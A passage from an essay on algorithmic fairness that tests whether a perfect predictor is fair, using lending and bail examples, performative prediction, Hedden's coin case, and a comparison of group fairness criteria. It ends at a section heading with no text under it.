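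With a perfect predictor, the system's own rule and the ultimate rule always give the same result. If the police arrest one group more readily, a perfect predictor of rearrest will follow an unfair rule in every case.

Castro also shows that the same kind of error can matter in one use and not in another. Suppose men commit more violent offenses than women while awaiting trial, and a calibrated tool wrongly labels a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women as high risk. If the label brings a voucher for free anger-management counseling, Castro sees nothing unfair, since the men can decline the offer. Now suppose the label means being denied bail, and a court equalizes the false positive rates by using a lower risk threshold for women. Castro considers this deeply unfair to the women, even though the rates match.

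The diagnosis does not fit demographic parity as well, because parity does not depend on whether a system applies any rule accurately. People who favor parity often do so because they object to the rule itself. Defenders of the perfect predictor can accept much of what Castro says. Formal fairness is one kind of fairness, and a perfect predictor has it. The weak claim requires only formal fairness, but the strong claim also requires the ultimate rule to be fair.

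### Treating people as free

A more radical objection is that no prediction, however accurate, is a fair basis for governing people. Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, bases this objection on Rawls's idea that a just society treats its members as free. Free people can form and revise their own idea of a good life, and their claims count because they make them. Schultz argues that treating a person as something to predict, as an algorithm does, is incompatible with treating them as free. His example is a court that denies bail because COMPAS gives a 75% chance that the defendant will flee. He thinks the objection applies even when the prediction is a probability rather than a certainty, since the defendant is still being treated as predictable.

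Part of this argument is weak. Schultz says that algorithms cannot regard us as free because they don't think at all, but a paper form doesn't think either, and what matters is how the court treats the defendant. Predicting what people will do also doesn't always deny their freedom. We rely on friends to keep their promises without thinking them any less free.

Schultz is more persuasive on the reply that a human makes the final decision. He says the judge's presence is "merely performative" if the algorithm's output is the judge's only reason, but the procedure may still treat the defendant as free if the judge has independent reasons to offer the defendant. So the objection is mainly about the reasons officials give people, which a perfect score would not supply.

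Perfect accuracy removes one complaint. A defendant given a 75% chance of fleeing can say that he might be one of the 25% who would come back for trial. Under a perfect predictor, no defendant predicted to flee could truthfully say this, but he could still say that he has not fled and wants the chance to decide for himself. Although a perfect forecast implies that he would decide to flee, we normally let people make their own choices even when we are confident how they will choose, at least if the harm is not too great. This complaint is much stronger against detention than against refusing a loan, which doesn't stop anyone from doing anything.

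The philosopher Renée Jorgensen takes a milder position about law enforcement. She argues that the right to be treated as an individual allows statistical prediction, but requires that people be able to anticipate which facts about them will count as predictors and act to avoid them. It also rules out using unchosen characteristics as evidence of lawbreaking. These conditions concern a predictor's inputs, so even a perfect predictor could fail them, for example by relying on events in a person's childhood.

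### Two scores with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues themselves prove that oblivious tests, which use only outcomes, group labels and scores, cannot detect some differences in fairness. They compare two ways a lender's most accurate score might arise.

In the first, group membership is correlated with repayment, and the lender also sees each applicant's financial activity. The most accurate score adds the two together. Write A = 1 for one group and A = −1 for the other, and X for the financial record. The score is A + X, and the chance of repayment is

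P(repays) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × score))

Two applicants with the same record, X = 0.5, but from different groups get scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The lender puts their chances of repaying at 95% and 27%. Hardt and colleagues say this score seems to be "profiling" people by group.

In the second scenario, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier on average. The most accurate score is a measure of wealth. Applicants with scores of 1.5 and −0.5 still have 95% and 27% chances of repaying, but now because one has more money. This doesn't seem directly discriminatory to Hardt and colleagues.

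Hardt and colleagues choose the distributions so that outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint statistics in both scenarios. Any oblivious test must therefore produce the same result for both scores. Both fail equalized odds, for instance. Even seeing the lender's other data would not help much without knowing what the variables mean or what causes what. They conclude that neither passing nor failing such a test proves whether a score is fair.

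The scores in this result are imperfect, but the lesson applies even more strongly to perfect predictors. If every forecast is correct, the joint statistics contain only each group's size and base rate. They are therefore identical for all perfect predictors on populations with the same group sizes and base rates as the bank's 200 applicants. Anyone who calls a predictor fair because Ŷ = Y for everyone is relying on statistics that leave out how the outcomes came about.

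### Forecasts that come true because of the decision

Suppose a bank's 200 applicants would all repay a loan at a low interest rate and all default at a high one. The bank's model flags 40 people in group A and 70 in group B as likely to default. The bank lends to everyone but charges those it flagged the high rate. The flagged applicants all default, and everyone else repays.

| | Original example: A | Original example: B | Self-fulfilling: A | Self-fulfilling: B |
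|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts of repayment | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Correct forecasts of default | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Would repay at the low rate | 60 | 30 | 100 | 100 |

The last row assumes that the loans in the original example are at the low rate. The other rows are identical and contain everything an oblivious test can use. The model therefore passes every such test that the original perfect predictor passes, even though 110 people defaulted only because the bank expected them to.

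In this case, every forecast would have come true no matter whom the model flagged, even if it had chosen people by lottery or flagged only group B. A model that flagged nobody would also have been perfect, since all 200 would have repaid, and it would have satisfied demographic parity. It is hard to deny that it would have been fairer to the 110 people than the model the bank used. So the strong claim is false if a perfect predictor is any predictor whose forecasts match what happens.

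The weak claim still holds, because the difference between 60% and 30% is not the only thing wrong here. But the bank can't defend that difference in the usual way, by pointing to the groups' different repayment rates, because its forecasts caused those rates to differ.

Real cases are less extreme, but researchers have studied the mechanism in detail. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Its co-author Moritz Hardt had earlier defended the ideal predictor. The paper's first example is a bank that charges risky applicants more, which makes them more likely to default. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) adds the reverse case, in which a model recommends more low-interest loans and so enables some people who looked risky to repay. The old lending records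 would not have shown that they could.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that such effects made economic forecasting hopeless, since publishing a forecast would change what it predicted. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), three later scholars replied that some forecast will still equal the outcome it causes if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. But more than one forecast may do so. Suppose that when the bank forecasts a probability p of default, the real probability becomes 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 are then all exactly right, and the applicant has good reason to care which one the bank makes, because it determines the real probability of default.

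*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model that predicts a high chance of death, after which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. It also describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, so that staff can intervene. If the intervention works, the patient stays well and the prediction looks like a false alarm. Judged by recorded outcomes, a model may therefore seem more accurate because it led to harm, or less accurate because it helped prevent it.

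The same problem affects an example that Loi and colleagues use to support equalized odds. A city gives cash to families whose children would otherwise leave school early. The children who leave should have had the same chance of receiving it whatever their race. But if the cash works, the children who receive it stay in school. The children recorded as leaving would then mostly be those the program missed, so the city could not use their records to check whether the chances were equal. Loi and colleagues say in a footnote that their theory is not meant to solve such problems.

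Patty and Penn use the broader term "algorithmic endogeneity" for cases where the data depend on the algorithm. They argue that greater accuracy doesn't always make people better off. Measure a person's payoffs relative to a correct decision, and let λ be the gain from a false negative and γ the gain from a false positive. The expected payoff is then

λ × P(false negative) + γ × P(false positive)

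A perfect algorithm makes no errors, so no one gains or loses from them. Someone who would benefit from an error, such as a dangerous defendant whom a court might wrongly judge harmless, is therefore worse off with a perfect algorithm than with a fallible one. This comparison assumes that the prediction doesn't change the person's behavior. When it does, as with the bank's borrowers, two error-free algorithms can leave the same person in very different positions.

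An algorithm is "envy free" if nobody, before it classifies them, would prefer to belong to the other group. Patty and Penn prove that with two possible decisions this is equivalent to equal error rates, as long as people's preferences don't depend on their group. The bank's model has equal error rates, but an applicant from group B would much rather be in group A, where the chance of being flagged is 40% instead of 70%. The theorem doesn't apply to the bank because it assumes that people act before the algorithm classifies them, whereas the bank first sets the interest rate, which then determines what its borrowers do.

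### Predicting the outcome of each possible decision

Defenders of the premise can reply that the bank's model should have predicted what each applicant would do under each decision the bank might make. Let Y(low) be 1 if an applicant would repay at the low rate, and Y(high) be 1 if she would repay at the high rate. Everyone in the example has Y(low) = 1 and Y(high) = 0. If we check the bank's forecasts against Y(low), 110 of them are wrong. The true positive rate is 60% in group A and 30% in group B, so the model fails equalized odds, as it should. A perfect predictor of Y(low) would forecast repayment for all 200 people.

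This is a good reply to the self-fulfilling case. It explains what was wrong with the model while keeping the idea that a perfect predictor is fair. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests a similar technical remedy, predicting default separately for each interest rate. But the premise is then about what would have happened, as it was for refused applicants, and not about the "actual outcome". The bank's records show only that 110 people defaulted at the high rate. At the low rate, all of them might have repaid, or none of them.

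*Dissecting Performative Prediction* also describes a harder problem. Customers who know about the model may change their payment patterns to get a better score, and those patterns may then no longer predict default as they did before. An applicant's behavior then depends on the bank's whole lending rule as well as on the rate she gets, so a predictor would have to be right about what everyone would do under each rule the bank could adopt.

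At that point the bank is also choosing which incentives to give each group. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) discusses two approaches. One steers the population over time until the groups respond in the same way. The other, which the paper proposes, assumes that some inequalities between groups will persist and uses a two-stage mechanism to achieve fairness despite them. The paper notes that using incentives in this way involves moral tradeoffs. With accurate predictions, the bank could foresee the results of each approach, but it would still have to decide which groups should bear the burdens.

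Knowing how each possible decision about a person would turn out does not determine which one is right. Some borrowers would repay a loan at either a low or a high interest rate. The bank could charge them the high rate because it knows they will pay, and its forecasts would be correct whichever rate it chose. Whether that is fair depends on what a lender may charge people who have no better offer. A court might know that a defendant would commit a crime if released without conditions, but not if supervised or detained. Whether it owes him supervision rather than detention depends on what supervision would cost and how much his freedom matters, and the court could decide this wrongly even if it predicted all three outcomes correctly.

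## What a perfect predictor shows about imperfect ones

Real predictors make mistakes about who will repay or reoffend, so the fairness of a perfect predictor matters in practice only if it implies something about imperfect ones. The graded claim, that predictors become fairer as they come closer to the outcome, would provide that link. If it is true, a bank makes its model fairer whenever it makes the model more accurate. Hedden's main argument is a problem for this claim because his example is a predictor that makes many mistakes and still seems entirely fair.

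### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden imagines that everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, an algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

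Room A contains 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 get heads, so the algorithm is wrong about 3 people in the first group and 1 in the second. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 get heads, so it is wrong about 4 people in each group.

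| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of those who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

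The algorithm violates equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. He still calls it perfectly fair because it ignores which room people are in, the label is plainly the right thing to consult, and no other algorithm could be expected to do as well. He concludes that the ten violated criteria are not necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something else is wrong. He thinks calibration may be necessary, but *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes this on the grounds that we don't think poor calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair.

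If Hedden is right, this algorithm is perfectly fair even though it is wrong about 12 of 40 people, so a predictor can be fair without matching the outcome. A clairvoyant who foresaw every toss would be wrong about nobody, but couldn't be any fairer. The graded claim would then be false, but the strong claim would survive, because the clairvoyant would still be as fair as any predictor can be.

Hedden is concerned only with unfairness to people because of their group, and a predictor can be much less accurate without being less fair in that sense. Suppose a predictor ignored the labels and guessed at random. On average it would be wrong about 10 people in each room. Someone with a coin labeled 0.75 could reasonably complain that it had ignored good evidence, but nobody could complain that it had favored one of the rooms. This example counts against a defender of the graded claim who could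 reply that the algorithm is fair because it makes the best use of the information available.

### Clear cases and close ones

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because everyone there has a nearly fair coin, and their tosses are hard to predict. This is an example of what economists and statisticians call infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use it to criticize equalized odds and similar criteria. They think the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern people at the margin, who only just qualify for a loan or for release. Error rates also count people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even when a court or bank holds everyone to the same standard.

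Suppose detaining a defendant has a cost c, preventing a violent crime has a benefit b, and the defendant's risk of committing one is r. Detention is worthwhile if r × b is greater than c, or equivalently if

r > c / b

If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one crime, the threshold is 25%, and it applies to every defendant if the harms and benefits of detention are the same for each. Corbett-Davies and Goel applied this threshold to risk estimates for the COMPAS defendants in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, but the estimates were no less informative for them. The AUC, a common measure of how informative estimates are, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who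 doesn't. It was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants.

The least harmful way to equalize the false positive rates would be to set the threshold at 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these figures, but then says that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) A court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could hurt both groups, because victims of violent crime often come from the offender's own community.

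A court could also equalize the rates by using worse predictions. When Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually blurred the differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. This is a problem for Hardt and colleagues' suggestion that equalized odds encourages decision-makers to collect better data. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, and so does a random one, but the best predictor a court can build will usually violate it if base rates differ. So the fact that a perfect predictor passes a test doesn't show that a good but imperfect one should.

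False positive rates can also fall when a group's situation gets worse. Suppose there are 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend, and a court detains 30 of them. Prosecutors then start charging people with minor drug offenses, which brings in another 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate drops from 30% to 15%, although nobody in the original group is better off and 100 more people face charges.

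Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and treating equally risky people alike. This is probably the closest practical counterpart to the idea that a perfect predictor is fair, but they don't offer it as a complete account of fairness. They note that arrest records may be biased, that detaining some people may do more harm than detaining others, and that a university may have good reasons to apply different standards in order to admit a diverse class.

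Their approach also raises the question of whether to use group membership as evidence, which never comes up with a perfect predictor because group membership adds nothing once the outcome is known. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Hedden describes a similar case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and each coin in room B a 0.3 chance. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on the room. Hedden would tentatively accept this, but he can then no longer defend the algorithm by saying that it ignores rooms.

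### When the outcome is an amount

Nobody can foresee the result of a coin toss, so the best forecast is the coin's chance of landing heads. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) make a similar point in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, replying to Hardt and colleagues' remark about the ideal predictor. They divide an outcome into a signal, which depends on people's characteristics, and noise, which no method can predict. They therefore argue that the perfect prediction in practice is the signal. They think this is easy to miss with yes-or-no outcomes, where matching the outcome seems a natural ideal, and that the intuition about perfect classifiers is less compelling when the outcome is a quantity.

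Suppose a bank predicts how much of a large business loan each borrower will repay. Its forecast X is as accurate as any forecast can be, and the amount repaid is Y = X + noise. The forecasts average $60,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B. Within each group they have a standard deviation of $10,000, and so does the noise. If everything follows a normal distribution, then among people in a group with average forecast m who end up repaying y, the average forecast was

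E(X | Y = y, G) = (m + y) / 2

Among borrowers who repaid $45,000, the average forecast was therefore $52,500 in group A and $37,500 in group B. Most of those in group A had repaid less than forecast, while most of those in group B had repaid more. The natural extension of equalized odds to amounts requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same outcome, so the best possible forecast violates it.

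The bank could satisfy this condition by replacing each forecast X with 2X − m. But then two applicants who are both expected to repay $50,000 would get forecasts of $40,000 in group A and $70,000 in group B. If the forecasts were more spread out in one group than in the other, the bank would also have to add random errors to some forecasts. Baer and colleagues consider such adjustments counterproductive. They propose comparing people with the same signal instead of people with the same outcome, which is close to what Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend.

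The best achievable forecast may lack a property that the perfect forecast has, which weakens the case for using a perfect predictor as a model for real ones. The problem comes from noise rather than from amounts as such, since it also arises with coins. It doesn't refute the premise as a thought experiment, because we can still imagine someone who knows that a borrower will repay exactly $45,000.

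The graded claim faces a further difficulty when the outcome is an amount, because closeness can be measured in several ways. Suppose one predictor misses every borrower's repayment by $10,000. Another is exactly right about half the borrowers and misses the rest by $18,000. The second has the smaller average error, $9,000, but the first has the smaller average squared error. We can't say which is closer to the outcome without first deciding whether a few large mistakes are worse than many small ones, and that is partly a question about fairness.

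### Predictions based on other people

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that most predictions about people differ from those in Hedden's example. We can discover a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times to see how often they reoffend, so tools such as COMPAS rely on what similar defendants did. Viganò and colleagues argue that Hedden's example covers only predictions based on a person's own data, and so establishes nothing about predictions based on other people's data.

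They explain the logic with an example about whales. Suppose someone claims that only blue whales are healthy, and we then find a healthy red one. The general claim is false, but if there are two types of whale, being blue might still be necessary for health in the type the red whale doesn't belong to. In the same way, equalized odds might be necessary for fairness when predictions are based on other people's data, even though the coin algorithm is fair without it.

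According to Viganò and colleagues, the distinction matters because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. A car insurer that sets a driver's premium from her own accident record charges her for what she did, while one that uses the accidents of other drivers of her age and sex charges her partly for what they did. Viganò and colleagues think using other people's records this way is wrong unless something outweighs the objection, as when a doctor uses statistics about other patients to save someone's life. Even then, fairness might require the harm from mistaken predictions to be proportionate across groups, and equalized odds might be the right test of that.

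The repeated "might" matters because the argument leaves open the possibility that no such criterion is necessary. Hertweck (2023), in a summary also called *People are not coins*, accepts Hedden's argument as correct and disputes only its relevance to machine learning.

The reply is less convincing when the example uses real behavior, such as defaulting on a loan, instead of coins. In that version, Hedden allows any calibrated algorithm, including one that learned from other people's records. Such an algorithm might wrong someone by judging her on what others did, but it wouldn't wrong her because of her room, since rooms are still assigned at random.

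A perfect predictor could also violate the principle that people should be treated as individuals. A model trained on other people's records could be right about everyone and still treat each person as an example of a type. If that is unfair, an equally accurate model based on each person's own history would be fairer, and the strong claim is false. Equalized odds couldn't correct this unfairness, because it concerns how the harm of misclassification is distributed, and a perfect predictor misclassifies no one.

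### Removing the errors in one group

We can test the graded claim more directly with the bank's 200 applicants. The ordinary predictor makes 20 errors in each group, 40 in total. Suppose the bank gets better data about group A and removes every error there, while its forecasts for group B stay the same. The table compares this change with two others.

| Measure | Ordinary | Errors removed in A | Errors removed in B | Perfect for A, refuses all of B |
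|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Total errors | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80%, 80% | 100%, 80% | 80%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20%, 20% | 0%, 20% | 20%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Approvals, A and B | 56, 38 | 60, 38 | 56, 30 | 60, 0 |

When the bank removes the errors in group A, nobody's forecast gets worse and total errors fall by half. But equalized odds no longer holds, because people who would repay now always get a loan in group A but only 80% of the time in group B. The gap in approvals also grows from 18 to 22.

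Six people in group B would repay and still don't get a loan. Under the ordinary predictor, the bank wrongly rejected a fifth of the creditworthy applicants in each group. With the new predictor, it makes this mistake only in group B, so the six have a new complaint even though their treatment hasn't changed. The bank could remove that complaint by deliberately misjudging group A again, but this would help nobody in group B. It seems more sensible to keep the better forecasts and say that the bank should make a similar effort for group B. Someone who says this can consistently think that the new predictor is better overall but less fair, which the graded claim rules out.

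Removing only group B's errors also breaks equalized odds, but in group B's favor. In group B, six more people who would repay get loans and 14 who would default no longer do, so approvals fall from 38 to 30. More accurate predictions for the group with the lower repayment rate can therefore widen the gap in approvals.

The predictor in the last column is a harder case for the graded claim. It is perfect for group A but forecasts default for everyone in group B. It makes 30 errors, fewer than the ordinary predictor's 40, so it matches the outcome more closely. Yet a bank that turns away all of group B is plainly not fairer than one that judges both groups equally well. The graded claim is therefore false if closeness means the total number of errors.

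A defender could limit the claim to changes that make nobody's forecast worse. That excludes the last predictor, which refuses 24 people in group B whom the ordinary one correctly approved. But it doesn't exclude removing errors only in group A. Whether the limited claim is true then depends on whether the six applicants' new complaint is about fairness.

Accuracy can still matter to fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas. Using more information would make this bank more accurate and fairer. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) uses the term "disparate benefit" for accuracy gains that mostly help disadvantaged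 groups. For example, a lender that predicts repayment better could offer cheaper car loans to low-risk families who now pay high rates.

### A more accurate credit model with a wider gap

Whether greater accuracy makes a model fairer has to be checked in each case. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. A simple statistical model had an AUC of 0.734 and a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67. This ratio is the approval rate of a marginalized group divided by that of the other applicants. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58.

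The overall default rate gives some reason to doubt that the more accurate model's lower ratio simply reflects a real difference in repayment, which is how someone who accepts the weak claim might defend it against a charge of unfairness. A perfect predictor would approve exactly those who repay, so its ratio would be the marginalized group's repayment rate divided by the other applicants' rate. The second rate can't be more than 100%, so the ratio would be above 0.58 if fewer than 42% of the marginalized group would default. That seems likely, since the overall default rate is 15.2%. The neural network would then be closer to the outcome than the simple model, but further from a perfect predictor's approval ratio.

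Among applicants who would repay, the simple model also approved the marginalized group at a rate 16.5 percentage points lower than the others. A perfect predictor would eliminate this gap, and unequal repayment rates can't justify it, because everyone in the comparison would repay.

Alcarva found that the disparities could be reduced with a fairly small loss of accuracy. Giving different weights to the training examples raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model during training if its output reveals group membership, gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. That made it more accurate than the original simple model and much closer to equal approval rates. These results come from a single lender, but they are enough to show that disparities don't always shrink as accuracy improves.

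*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) searched among models that perform about as well as COMPAS and found some with significantly smaller racial disparities. Two models can therefore be about equally accurate but treat groups differently. However, every model that performed about as well as COMPAS still had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants.

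### Errors that someone could have avoided

Lazar and Stone's *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) proposes a standard that fits the bank's case better than either equalized odds or the graded claim. A model is just, on their view, only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline in its performance for advantaged ones. They defend this by arguing that researchers and institutions have long built their measurements around people who are better off, so models tend to work less well for everyone else and help keep those people at a disadvantage.

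Suppose group B is disadvantaged and the bank has removed all its errors about group A. If the bank could reduce its errors about group B by collecting similar data about that group, it fails the standard. If nothing could reduce those errors, the bank may pass despite violating equalized odds, and it has no reason to start misjudging group A again. The ordinary predictor, which satisfies equalized odds, also fails if the bank could easily have served group B better.

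Lazar and Stone also think the seriousness of the injustice depends on why a model performs worse for one group. It is less serious when the cause is infra-marginality, which is relatively innocent, and more serious when the cause is itself objectionable. For example, exam-monitoring software works poorly for students with darker skin partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. It is also worse for a state or a large company to rely on such a model than for a small contractor to do so.

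This gives Lazar and Stone a reply to Hedden's coin example. They accept that the algorithm commits no injustice there, but they think this is because nothing is at stake, neither room is disadvantaged, and the difference in errors is a statistical accident. They think the game would start to seem unfair if it went on for many rounds with real benefits and burdens. Hedden says that adding payoffs would change nothing. Lazar and Stone's own standard gives them little help, because nobody can predict the coins in room B any better, so the algorithm would meet the standard however high the stakes were. If the repeated game does seem unfair, this is probably because people keep losing out through bad luck, and a society could compensate them without changing the predictions.

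The standard doesn't specify how large a decline for the advantaged group is "disproportionate". It also can't explain every difference in fairness between models, according to Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*. They compare two systems that send police to the same neighborhoods. One uses past crime data to forecast where crime will happen, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to locate crimes that have just been reported. They think the forecasts would seem less fair even if both systems had equal false positive rates. They argue that this is because past crime locations are often informative only because segregation and poverty have concentrated crime in certain places, whereas a recording of a crime would be good evidence in a just society too. They recommend more caution about punishing or policing people based on the first kind of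 evidence. If they are right, acting on one perfect predictor could be less acceptable than acting on another.

### Treating perfect prediction as an ideal

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) criticize a way of thinking that the graded claim resembles. In political philosophy, ideal theory is the approach of describing a perfectly just society and then judging the actual world by how far it falls short. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most work on algorithmic fairness takes the same approach on a small scale. Researchers choose an ideal, express it as a formula, and adjust an algorithm to bring it closer to the ideal.

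They describe three problems with this. An ideal can cause people to overlook injustices it doesn't cover. It also doesn't show how to improve things, because the same shortfall can have different causes and reducing it directly may do harm. For example, some people conclude from the ideal of a society without racial distinctions that governments should end affirmative action now, which could leave the effects of past discrimination in place. Finally, an ideal doesn't establish who is responsible for fixing a problem.

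Fazelpour and Lipton aim these criticisms mainly at parity criteria, but they also apply to the graded claim. Suppose a bank makes 20 errors in group B. It may have too little data on the group, its records may be wrong, or repayment may depend on events that nobody can foresee. Measuring the distance from a perfect predictor gives the same result in all three cases, but the bank should respond differently to each. The argument against demographic parity is less vulnerable to these objections because it uses the perfect predictor only as a counterexample, not as a model to imitate.

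Fazelpour and Lipton also point out that parity criteria only compare people with one another. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner without reading their files treats all groups the same and wrongs many of the prisoners. Considering accuracy is more useful here, because it at least shows that the judge is often mistaken.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) raises a similar concern about the focus on discrimination, asking whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing anyone for a crime that hasn't happened, or to a system that defendants can't understand or challenge. He argues that the focus on disparities has drawn attention away from these objections, but he doesn't claim that they succeed.

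Narayanan's main example is software that screens job applicants through video interviews or simple games. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether the products predict job performance. Journalists found that one such tool, Retorio, scored a candidate much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the same video. If a tool's scores are close to random, they will tend to satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, so an audit of those criteria could easily miss the problem. Narayanan thinks the tools still harm applicants, mostly those seeking low-paid work, by making them perform for a machine to get a job. He also thinks the software distracts employers from a hiring process that doesn't work, and he calls making the software fair "a bandage for a bandage". He acknowledges,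 though, that it is hard to test whether fairness efforts delay deeper reforms, and that public pressure over bias has led some companies to fix or withdraw discriminatory systems.

Perfect prediction would solve only part of this. An accurate hiring tool would no longer reject people because of their bookshelves, but applicants might still find the process demeaning. For other problems, imagining a perfect predictor can be misleading. Narayanan describes governments that used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from flawed data and with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the cabinet resigned over the resulting scandal. A perfect predictor would never accuse an innocent person, so nobody would need to appeal a false accusation. But real systems make mistakes, and for people they may wrongly accuse, the right to appeal can matter more than a modest gain in accuracy.

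## Which group fairness criteria the premise supports

The perfect predictor can serve as a counterexample even if it is a poor model for real predictors. If it is fair, then a criterion it fails can't be required for fairness in every case. Hardt and colleagues used this reasoning against demographic parity. The perfect predictor satisfies nearly all the other well-known criteria, so the same reasoning can't help anyone choose among them.

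### Putting Ŷ = Y into the definitions

Suppose each group contains some people with the outcome and some without it, so that all the rates below exist. For a perfect predictor we can replace Ŷ with Y in each definition. For any group g:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) = 1

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | Y = 0, G = g) = 0

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) = 1

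P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = P(Y = 1 | G = g)

The first two lines establish equalized odds, and the third establishes predictive parity. If the predictor gives the score R = Y, it is also calibrated, because the only scores are 1 and 0, and everyone who scores 1 has the outcome while nobody who scores 0 does. The last line shows that a group's rate of positive predictions is its base rate, so demographic parity holds if and only if the groups' base rates are equal.

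The table also includes equal overall accuracy, which requires the same share of correct forecasts in every group, and conditional demographic parity, which compares only people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as income.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Value for a perfect predictor | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 1 and 0 | Always |
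| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 1 | Always |
| Calibration within groups | Share with the outcome at each score | 1 at score 1, 0 at score 0 | Always |
| Equal overall accuracy | Share of correct forecasts | 1 | Always |
| Demographic parity | Share of positive predictions | The group's base rate | Only if base rates are equal |
| Conditional demographic parity | Share of positive predictions among similar people | The base rate among those people | Only if those base rates are equal |

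A perfect predictor can satisfy conditional demographic parity and fail ordinary demographic parity. Suppose that in both groups, 70% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants would repay. Group A has 80 high-income applicants and 20 low-income ones, while group B has 20 high-income applicants and 80 low-income ones. Then 56 + 4 = 60 people would repay in group A and 14 + 16 = 30 in group B. The perfect predictor approves people with the same income at the same rate in both groups, but it approves twice as many people from group A overall.

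Some perfect predictors also satisfy looser versions of demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues mention one based on the "80% rule" from the legal literature, which compares approval rates as a ratio. A perfect predictor passes if the lower group's base rate is at least 80% of the higher group's. It would pass with base rates of 60% and 50%, but not with the bank's 60% and 30%.

Hedden's list in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* has eleven criteria, and a perfect predictor satisfies all of them except demographic parity when base rates differ. (One of the ten compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and Hedden counts it as satisfied when there are no errors to compare.)

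Passing these tests is weak evidence of fairness, however, because a predictor that is always wrong also passes most of them. If a bank approved exactly the applicants who would default, its true positive rate, positive predictive value and accuracy would be 0 in both groups, and its false positive rate would be 1, so it would satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity and equal overall accuracy. Of the four criteria that a perfect predictor always satisfies, the bank would fail only calibration, which also requires the scores to match the actual outcomes.

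### Why an imperfect predictor cannot pass them all

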